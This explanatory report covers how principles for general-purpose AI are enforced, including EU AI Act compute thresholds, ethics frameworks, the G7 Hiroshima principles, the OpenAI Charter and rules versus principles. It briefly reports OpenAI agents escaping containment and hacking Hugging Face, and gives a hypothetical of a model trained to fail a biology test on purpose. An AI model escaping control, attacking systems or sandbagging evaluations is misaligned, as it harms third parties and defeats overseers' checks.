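# Principles for the responsible development of general-purpose AI and how they are enforced

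## General-purpose AI and the steps from principle to enforcement

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can answer a legal question, write software, translate a letter and operate other programs. A model's developer is the company that trains it and makes it available. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

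Governments, companies and researchers have written many principles for developing general-purpose AI models responsibly, such as that models should be secure or that developers should test them for dangers before release. It is easy to agree with a principle, but getting a developer to follow it when doing so takes money or time requires some form of enforcement. Current forms range from a company's own published policy to fines under European law. A few features of the technology complicate nearly all of them.

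### From one model per task to one model for many

Most machine-learning systems before the 2020s did a single job. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how engineers gathered labelled examples for one task, trained a model on them, and started again with new data and a new model for the next task. A model could depend so heavily on its original task that one which detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s engineers learned to adapt a network that already did one task to a related one with some further training. Around 2020 developers began to train single models on very large datasets, and these "foundation models" could be adapted to a very broad range of uses. Much of what such a model can do emerges from the data without anyone having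 designed it.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes this a legal category. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can integrate into various products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Critics called it vague, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, responded with guidelines whose criteria are the amount of computation used in training (at least 10^23 arithmetic operations) and the kinds of output the model can generate.

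The Act uses a second term, general-purpose AI *system*, for a product built on such a model. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT is the model underneath it. OpenAI makes both, but often different companies make the model and the system, and then it matters which company a rule addresses.

### Why ordinary product rules fit badly

Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended use. The Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, took this approach and sorted AI systems by use, from prohibited uses through high-risk ones down to those with no special obligations. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer does not know during training whether customers will use it in a tax office or a video game. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and legislators then had to write separate rules for the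 models. Gstrein and colleagues recount that these rules were among the most contested parts of the negotiations, which ended in December 2023 after a 36-hour session.

Another company, the downstream product maker, often sits between a model's developer and its final user. A software firm might rent access to a model, build a note-taking tool for doctors on it, and sell the tool to a hospital. If the model tends to invent drug names, the tool is likely to do the same, and so may every other medical product built on that model, unless each maker notices the fault and works around it. The software firm can filter outputs or change its instructions to the model, but it usually cannot retrain the model or inspect the training data. This is the case for placing duties on developers. Members of the European Parliament made a version of this argument in 2023, when they called for looking at the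 whole value chain so that developers would deal with problems such as language bias early on, whatever the final application.

One argument for regulating product makers as well as developers is that product makers know better who will read the model's output. The danger from an invented drug name, for example, depends heavily on whether a doctor or a novelist reads it, and rules for developers alone would not cover such risks. If only product makers had duties, though, they would be responsible for faults they can't fix. The AI Act puts duties on both and requires developers to give product makers documentation about the model.

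However, most of the evidence stays with the developer, which alone has the training records, internal test results and unreleased versions. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, note that the EU's AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, can request information about design, training and energy use that a product maker has no right to see. The general public sees even less. Anthropic, itself a developer, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs."

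Outside experts with unusual access run into the same difficulty. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact the report and blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason may well be sound, but readers still have to take METR's word for a large part of the case.

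### Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators wanted heavier duties for the most capable general-purpose models, so they needed a way to pick those models out. They settled on training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out while training the model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

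C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly 9 × 10^24 operations if the model uses all of its parameters on every token.

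That model would fall just below the threshold in European law. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A model with such capabilities counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and its developer (the "provider" in the Act) takes on additional duties. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, and Recital 110, which appears in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, lists major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors among its examples.

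Compute is an attractive measure because a developer knows the figure early. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and their results depend on who wrote the questions. A large training run, by contrast, takes months of planning, and the developer must set aside the chips in advance. Recital 112, which Hannes Snellman also publishes, makes this point and requires the developer to notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will.

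Regulators care about what a model can do, but compute measures only what went into it. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI, which produces the *capabilities index*, calls this "software efficiency". Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and less than 4 × 10^24 after three. A model with that capability would then fall below the European threshold, though it would be just as dangerous as before.

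Recent evidence suggests that this is already a practical problem. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. The legal trigger depends on this number, and it was the developer who corrected the outside estimates.

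How much damage this does depends on where a law sets its threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting requirements at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses the same figure. A frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below that threshold but well above the European one of 10^25. Kaplan's figure is only an upper bound, so it does not show that any frontier model has fallen below 10^25.

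On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded more gloomily in *backslashN's Shortform* that proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may be close to failing, since smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than 10^26. That seems right, and it makes the worry weaker but doesn't remove it.

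The Act accounts for some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as one with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, though it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

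Scientists at the leading developers have begun to discuss using a measure other than compute. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss directly reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities. For now, compute works tolerably as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but poorly as a measure of danger.

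### Principle, commitment, standard and legal duty

People often use these words loosely, and confusing one with another causes a lot of misunderstanding about AI rules. The theft of a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, is a useful example of how they differ.

A *principle* is a general statement of what responsible development requires, such as "models should be secure". It does not specify who must meet it or how to test whether they have. A *commitment* is a named developer's public promise to do something, such as limit the number of employees who can copy a model's weights. It has no legal force of its own. A *standard* is a document that describes how to do something in enough detail for someone to check that it was done. For example, a security standard might specify who may have access to the weights, what the company must log and how often it must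 review the logs. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A *legal duty* is a requirement that a law imposes and that a court or public authority can enforce.

Making a principle law does not always make it precise. The AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity", which is hardly more exact than the principle. Article 55(2) of the Act, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, sets out where the detail comes from. Until a harmonised standard exists (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), a developer may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Once there is such a standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to have met the duties it covers. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that uses neither the code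 nor a standard must show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

### The four steps of enforcement

Any mechanism for enforcing a principle on developers, whether a regulator or a customer runs it, requires four things. Someone must specify the requirement clearly enough to distinguish a breach from compliance. Someone must observe what the developer does, and someone must judge whether that conduct meets the requirement. Finally, someone must be able to impose a sanction for a breach, such as a fine, a court order or removal from the market.

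Suppose a country wants to stop developers from releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If its law requires only "appropriate testing", a developer can ask the model ten easy questions and call that appropriate. So the country prescribes a test of 200 questions and bars the release of any model that answers more than 20 correctly. The developer runs the test in private, the model answers 90 correctly, and nobody outside the company finds out. The country then requires developers to file their results, but gives no office the authority to rule on them. Finally it appoints a regulator, who reads the file, declares a breach and sends a warning letter, but has no power to do more, so the developer keeps selling the model.

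An example of the first failure occurred in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, officials said that this incident, though public knowledge, did not meet the reporting threshold legislators had written into the law.

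Different parties can carry out different steps, and much of the argument over AI rules is about who should do which. In self-assessment, the developer carries out the first three steps itself by writing its own safety policy, running its own tests and deciding whether it has passed. The developer knows the model best and can act fastest, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable answer. In audit and certification, outsiders do the observing or the judging.

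In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of incident. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Such an order would cost a developer a great deal, but the state would need a different penalty for a company that skips a required test without causing an emergency.

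## AI ethics frameworks and the principles for general-purpose AI compared

Many of the best-known principles for AI are older than ChatGPT. Between 2017 and 2021 researchers, governments and international organisations wrote ethics frameworks for AI of every kind, from software that reads medical scans to software that ranks loan applicants. Later texts, above all the G7's Hiroshima principles of October 2023, address the organisations that build the most capable general-purpose models. The Hiroshima principles share much of their vocabulary with the ethics frameworks, but a developer would do rather different things depending on which it followed.

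### The ethics frameworks of 2017 to 2021

The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference for AI researchers in California held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Five of the 23 principles concern research, including one that teams should cooperate so that a race does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Thirteen concern ethics and values, such as privacy, human control and shared prosperity. The last five concern the longer term, and call for planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact and strict controls on AI systems able to improve or copy themselves.

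Only two of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles concern transparency. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the other is that AI used in court decisions should come with an explanation. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, called this much too narrow, because many actions of advanced AI would be too complex and subtle for people to notice. He wanted developers to be open about what their systems were for and how they worked.

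Governments agreed on their first common standard two years later, in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. The recommendation's five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for law, human rights and democracy, which covers fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but the countries that adhere to it are expected to do their best to follow it.

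The OECD revised its AI Principles in May 2024, partly because of general-purpose models. Under the revised version, organisations that build or use AI should also address misuse and uses outside the intended purpose. People should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The guidelines set seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. These are based on four ethical principles, including fairness. According to *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019), the group's idea of fairness includes a just distribution of benefits and costs and a way for people to seek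 redress. In July 2020 the experts turned the requirements into a checklist that developers fill in themselves.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is the longest of these frameworks and has the widest membership behind it. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reported that all 193 member states, including China, approved it. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, was not a member at the time. UNESCO lists four values and ten principles, some of them unusually definite. It says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should generally not hand life-and-death decisions to a machine. Member states apply the recommendation voluntarily.

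### What two surveys counted

In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. They found the documents by searching the web and following references from one to the next, then coded the text by hand and sorted it into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in only 14 and solidarity in six.

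The second large survey, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, covered fewer documents. It identified 47 principles in 36 prominent documents and grouped them into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in every document, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, professional responsibility in 78%, and human control of technology and the promotion of human values in 69% each.

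The surveys differ most on privacy, which appears in 56% of the larger sample and 97% of Fjeld's. This is probably because Fjeld's team picked well-known documents, which tend to be long and cover most topics, while the larger sample included many short statements. Both teams still found that a handful of themes recur nearly everywhere.

Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Neither survey has a separate heading for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. Few guideline writers thought of these as a separate topic in 2019.

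### The Hiroshima principles

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, negotiated principles for "advanced AI systems", a term that covers the most capable general-purpose models. Several American developers had made overlapping pledges at the White House that July. The final text is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which the seven leaders welcomed on 30 October 2023 in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). It asks developers to do eleven things:

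1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release. Outsiders as well as staff should test the system, with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release, and consider making it easier for users and outside researchers to report problems.
3. Publish a report on every significant new release, covering what the system can do, its limitations, and which uses are appropriate.
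4. Share information about incidents and risks with other developers, governments and researchers, including evaluation reports and attempts to get round safeguards.
5. Write, apply and disclose policies for managing risk, including privacy policies.
6. Protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data against outside attackers and disloyal insiders.
7. Where it is technically feasible, mark AI-generated content, for instance with a watermark, so that people can recognise it.
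8. Give priority to research on reducing societal, safety and security risks.
9. Give priority to systems that help with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Take appropriate measures over the data that go into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

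The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI* is a longer companion with the same eleven headings. Its most useful addition is a list of risks to test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws; control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure; and models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the code, developers should test in secure environments and at several points in a system's life. It also makes the sixth principle more specific by recommending that developers limit access to the weights and run a programme to detect insider threats.

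Neither text sets a standard that a model must meet in testing. If a developer's tests show that its model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer should take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk, but it decides for itself which steps are appropriate and whether they have worked.

Negotiators softened some of the language in the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The heading of the eleventh principle called for data "controls and audits" in the draft and "measures and protections" in the final version. The draft also included safeguards on training data "which could result in harmful model capabilities", such as, presumably, detailed papers on making a virus more contagious. The final principle covers bias, personal data and intellectual property instead, so data that might make a model dangerous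 now falls only under the general principle on risk. Negotiators strengthened the text in at least one place, by adding evaluation reports to the information that developers should share.

The G7 also promised tools for monitoring whether organisations follow the principles. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, the OECD developed a voluntary questionnaire for this purpose, and the answers are published online. The questionnaire makes it easier to see what a developer claims to do, but nobody is responsible under it for judging the answers or imposing a sanction.

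### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI had written principles for itself years earlier, in the Charter it published in 2018, when it was a small research organisation. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to spreading the benefits of AGI widely, doing the research needed to make it safe, staying at the leading edge of the technology, and cooperating with other institutions.

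OpenAI promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Few principles from any source are so specific about what a developer would give up. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed, so it could delay helping for as long as it liked.

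In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new set of five principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop and assist is not among them. The closest statement to it is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. Altman also promises openness about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not mention the Charter or say whether it still applies.

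OpenAI's formal mission statement has changed too. Its filings for 2016 and 2017 included the aim of helping the world build safe AI technology (Fortune, 2026). The missions of today's OpenAI foundation and company do not explicitly mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability, told Fortune that this will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. A mission statement is a weak restraint, but the omission gives board members less to cite if they want to object to a risky release.

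### Comparison by theme

The table sets the four ethics frameworks beside the Hiroshima texts and the Charter.

| Theme | Ethics frameworks (2017–2021) | Hiroshima texts and OpenAI Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A principle or requirement of its own for the EU group and UNESCO, and part of one for the OECD | In the G7 preamble; also a reason to manage data quality |
| Privacy | A right of the individual, with control over personal data | Protection of personal data, alongside intellectual property |
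| Transparency | Explanations for people whom a decision affects, and notice that they are dealing with AI | Public reports on a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Human oversight | People supervise AI and keep responsibility for its decisions | No separate principle; "human-centricity" in the preamble |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | General risk or impact assessment; strict controls on self-improving AI in the Asilomar principles | Internal and external testing, with a list of dangers in the G7 companion text |
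| Security of model weights | General protection against attack | Specific safeguards for weights, including against insiders |
| Risk thresholds | None, though UNESCO rules out some uses | None for releasing a model; the Charter has a trigger for ending competition |
| Incident sharing | Finding the cause of harm, and redress for people affected | Sharing with other developers, governments and researchers |
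| Documentation for downstream firms | General information for users; cooperation with suppliers since the OECD revision of 2024 | Reports clear enough for firms that deploy the system |
| Distribution of benefits | Shared prosperity, less inequality, help for poorer countries | Priority for global challenges; AGI that benefits everyone |

The main additions address features peculiar to general-purpose models. Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so security against theft becomes a separate subject. A model's abilities emerge from its training and may include some its developer never planned, so testing has to include a search for unexpected abilities. Rival developers train similar models in similar ways, so a failure at one is a useful warning to the others. The collection of AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues includes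 a similar list of dangers from President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on the day the G7 leaders welcomed their principles. Both lists include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

None of these texts sets a risk threshold, meaning a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to define such thresholds.

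The principles for general-purpose AI are weaker than the AI ethics frameworks mainly in how they protect individuals. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to help decide on loans, a rejected applicant should, under the OECD principles, get enough information to challenge the result. UNESCO goes further and asks for a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision. The Hiroshima principles contain nothing comparable for the applicant. The developer publishes a report on its model, which may help the bank but won't explain why it rejected this applicant.

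Some of this is justified, because the developer usually doesn't know about the bank or the applicant's income and so can't explain the decision. The G7 also described its principles as building on the OECD's, and all seven of its members belong to the OECD. The duties to individuals therefore still exist on paper, but they fall on the bank, which has less information about the model than the developer does.

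The G7 tried to deal with this in its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*, which extends the eleven principles to everyone who works with AI, according to their role. Small firms have found that difficult. At a G7 workshop in July 2025, summarised by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, participants most often named three principles as hard to apply: assessing risks before release, watching for problems afterwards, and working with technical standards. For higher-risk uses, the Canadian toolkit suggests buying from a trusted supplier that has already tested its system. This is sensible, but the small firm then depends on the developer's own testing again.

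Several words also have different meanings in the two sets of texts, which makes the texts seem to agree more than they do. Transparency towards a loan applicant means giving reasons for a decision, whereas transparency about a model means publishing a document that few applicants will read. A developer can truthfully call itself transparent in one sense without being transparent in the other.

The meaning of fairness narrows in a similar way. The EU experts and UNESCO both described it in social terms, as a matter of who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, and what people can do about unjust treatment. In the Hiroshima texts, fairness is mostly about bias that engineers look for in a model or its training data. Testing for bias doesn't address unequal access, such as a model being available only in rich countries.

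The meaning of human oversight has also changed. For the EU group, it meant that a person could supervise a system and step in. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems that remain "subject to human control" out of concern that an AI system might act against everyone's wishes, including its developer's. A bank clerk who can overrule a credit score provides the first kind of oversight but not the second. The Asilomar signatories were already asking for control over self-improving systems in 2017, and in that respect their principles are closer to today's debates than the OECD's are.

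### Mittelstadt's argument from medicine

None of this shows whether principles change what developers do. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made the best-known case for doubting that they do in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI frameworks had settled on principles close to the four taught in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Since those have been fairly successful in medicine, people hoped that similar ones would work for AI. Mittelstadt argued that the medical principles work because of four features of the profession, and that AI development has none of them.

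*Common aims and duties to the patient.* Doctor and patient both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer's staff work for a company whose interests can conflict with those of its users. OpenAI's Charter seems to address this by declaring that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But humanity, unlike an individual patient, cannot complain or sue, and the Charter gives no one the job of doing so on its behalf. Altman's principles of 2026 contain no fiduciary duty to humanity.

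AI development lacks medicine's long professional history. Doctors have spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, through oaths, codes and arguments over difficult cases, and medical schools teach the results. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common code or shared training in ethics, and the technology they build changes faster than a professional tradition could.

Medicine has proven methods for putting principles into practice. A hospital with a hard case can turn to an ethics committee, clinical guidelines and earlier cases. In 2019 AI developers had few tested ways to turn a principle such as "be fair" into a decision about a particular system. Conflicts between principles make this harder. UNESCO acknowledges that transparency may have to be balanced against privacy, safety and security, and calls for assessing each case in context, which leaves developers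 a great deal of freedom.

*Legal and professional accountability.* A doctor can lose their licence and face a malpractice claim for serious wrongdoing, but AI developers don't need a licence. In 2019, a company that ignored its own AI principles risked little beyond bad publicity unless it also broke the law.

Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles is no reason to expect good conduct and may hide deep disagreement about what words like fairness require. Jobin's team found differences in meaning that support his second point.

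The premise about methods is the most outdated. Developers now have red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, which the G7 referred to in 2023 as established techniques. These methods work much better for safety and security than for fairness or dignity. The premise about accountability has also weakened, because the EU and several American states have passed laws on frontier models. But legislators made this change, so it fits his conclusion that principles *alone* are not enough.

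Medicine complicates this argument because its principles and their enforcement developed together, each helping to shape the other. After the Tuskegee scandal, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, Congress passed a law in 1974 that required ethics review of research on people and created a commission to identify the underlying principles. The commission's Belmont Report appeared in 1979, and officials then used it to revise the federal rules. If principles and enforcement are developing together in AI too, a framework that had no effect on conduct in 2019 may still have been worth writing.

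### From the frameworks to the AI Act

Defenders of principles make roughly that argument when they say the value of principles lies in the standards and laws that come later. The OECD (2024) offered evidence for this in a report on the first five years of its recommendation. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but by January 2024 the countries that had adhered to the recommendation had 41. The OECD's database held 1,020 AI policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. This is a great deal of activity, but governments reported the initiatives themselves, and many countries would surely have written an AI strategy without the OECD. Stronger evidence is that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the principles directly.

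The EU's AI Act makes a better test, because some of its text can be traced to earlier frameworks. The clearest case is its definition of an AI system. The OECD updated its own definition in November 2023, a month before the negotiators in Brussels finished, and they adopted it. In both texts an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The OECD undoubtedly influenced the law, but a definition only determines what a law covers and doesn't require developers to do anything.

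Human oversight began as an ethical principle and became a legal duty. It was the first of the seven requirements that the EU expert group published in April 2019. Two years later the Commission proposed it as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and it is now Article 14 of the AI Act. The Act's preamble refers to the group's guidelines by name. The experts supplied the idea and some of the vocabulary. Legislators then added nearly everything that makes the duty enforceable by deciding which systems it covers, what the maker of a system must build into it, what the organisation using it must do, and which authority can impose a fine.

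The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act focused on intended purpose, in line with work at the OECD, as Lenhart and colleagues recount. That focus did not suit general-purpose models. The duties that the final Act places on developers of these models include technical documentation, information for downstream firms, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. These duties do not include human oversight or explaining a decision to the person it affects.

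These duties look much more like the Hiroshima principles than like the frameworks of 2019. It is hard to establish whether the G7 text shaped the Act, because the G7 finished its principles less than two months before the negotiations on the Act ended. The EU, France, Germany and Italy took part in both, and may simply have written the same ideas into two documents. A developer that skips an evaluation may break the law under the Act, whereas the G7 principles are only advice.

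## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

A legislator who requires developers to evaluate their models must also decide how precisely to specify the evaluation. The legislator can state a principle and let each developer work out how to meet it, or write a rule that requires or forbids a particular act. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with road traffic, where "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle and a limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule.

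### The strengths of principles and rules

A driver who knows the speed limit knows in advance what is legal, and a camera can check it cheaply. If the law requires only a reasonable speed, the driver finds out what is legal only when an officer or a court decides what was reasonable, and another officer might have decided differently. Rules give AI developers the same kind of certainty as a speed limit. They also cost less to enforce than principles, because the regulator only has to establish whether the developer did what the rule requires.

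But whoever writes a rule must already know which conduct would reduce the risk, and must rewrite the rule as the technology changes. A rule can also miss its target, as California's reporting threshold did when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

Rules also encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. A developer that knew the 200 questions in a prescribed biology test could train its model to fail those questions while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. A principle is harder to game this way, and it allows better methods that the legislator hadn't thought of. However, a developer willing to take large risks can interpret it loosely.

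Most legal systems mix principles and rules. A statute can state a principle, a regulator can add detail, and a technical standard can add more. The best mix changes over time. American nuclear regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues expect AI regulation to move in the opposite direction, from principles towards detailed rules. Nuclear regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas most expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies.

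The paper applies this reasoning to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

| Practice | Recommended form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Principle | Experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Principle | The science is young, and developers know best how to draw out a model's abilities |
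| Reporting and sharing information | Fairly specific rule | Governments know roughly what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Security, including of weights | In between | Details vary by system, but national security experts know a great deal |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Software companies already run such programmes |
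| Marking AI-generated content | Fairly specific, looser for new problems such as AI agents | Other fields have standards to adapt |
| Research on AI risks | Principle | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Principle | The best techniques keep changing |
| Controls and audits of training data | Principle for now | The risks from data are poorly understood |

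Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers start with broad principles for most practices, closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up the expertise to do so. More specific rules should follow as good methods emerge. A developer might, for example, have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

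The most important assumption behind this advice is that regulators can judge a developer's practice more easily than they can prescribe one. That is plausible for model evaluations, but a regulator that rejects a practice will have to explain what would have been adequate, and that explanation will be much like a rule. Schuett and colleagues concede that the argument from incentives is inconclusive. Developers' interests differ from the public's, which is a reason both to distrust them with vague principles and to expect them to game precise rules. If regulators don't have enough staff to supervise closely, a system of principles amounts to developers assessing themselves.

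### From "secure" to an inspector's evidence

Nearly everyone agrees that AI systems should be secure, partly because the principle is so broad. It could mean protecting against theft of a model, tampering with it, leaks of users' conversations, or prompts that trick the model into misbehaving. An inspector who had only this principle could not tell what counts as a breach.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This promise is relatively precise because weights are stored in files that a developer can locate and whose copies it can count. Weights are also a sensible thing to protect. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while someone who stole such a model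 could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights also take up terabytes, so they are harder to copy unnoticed than most secrets.

The promise leaves out tampering, users' data and the developer's research. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), deals with the methods and know-how behind a model, some of which a person can reveal in a short conversation. A rival with those methods and enough computing power could build a similar model without access to the weights. The word "invest" is also weak, because a company that spends slightly more on security has invested in it, whatever the result.

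**A security level.** RAND defined five levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random
- SL2: professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states

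The Seoul promise mentions insiders, and SL2 does not cover them, so SL3 is the lowest level that fits the promise. Naming a level gives the developer a target and lets outsiders ask whether it is high enough. RAND deliberately does not say which models need which level, so someone else has to decide. An inspector also can't observe a level directly. Two years without a known theft could mean that the defences are good, that nobody tried, or that nobody noticed.

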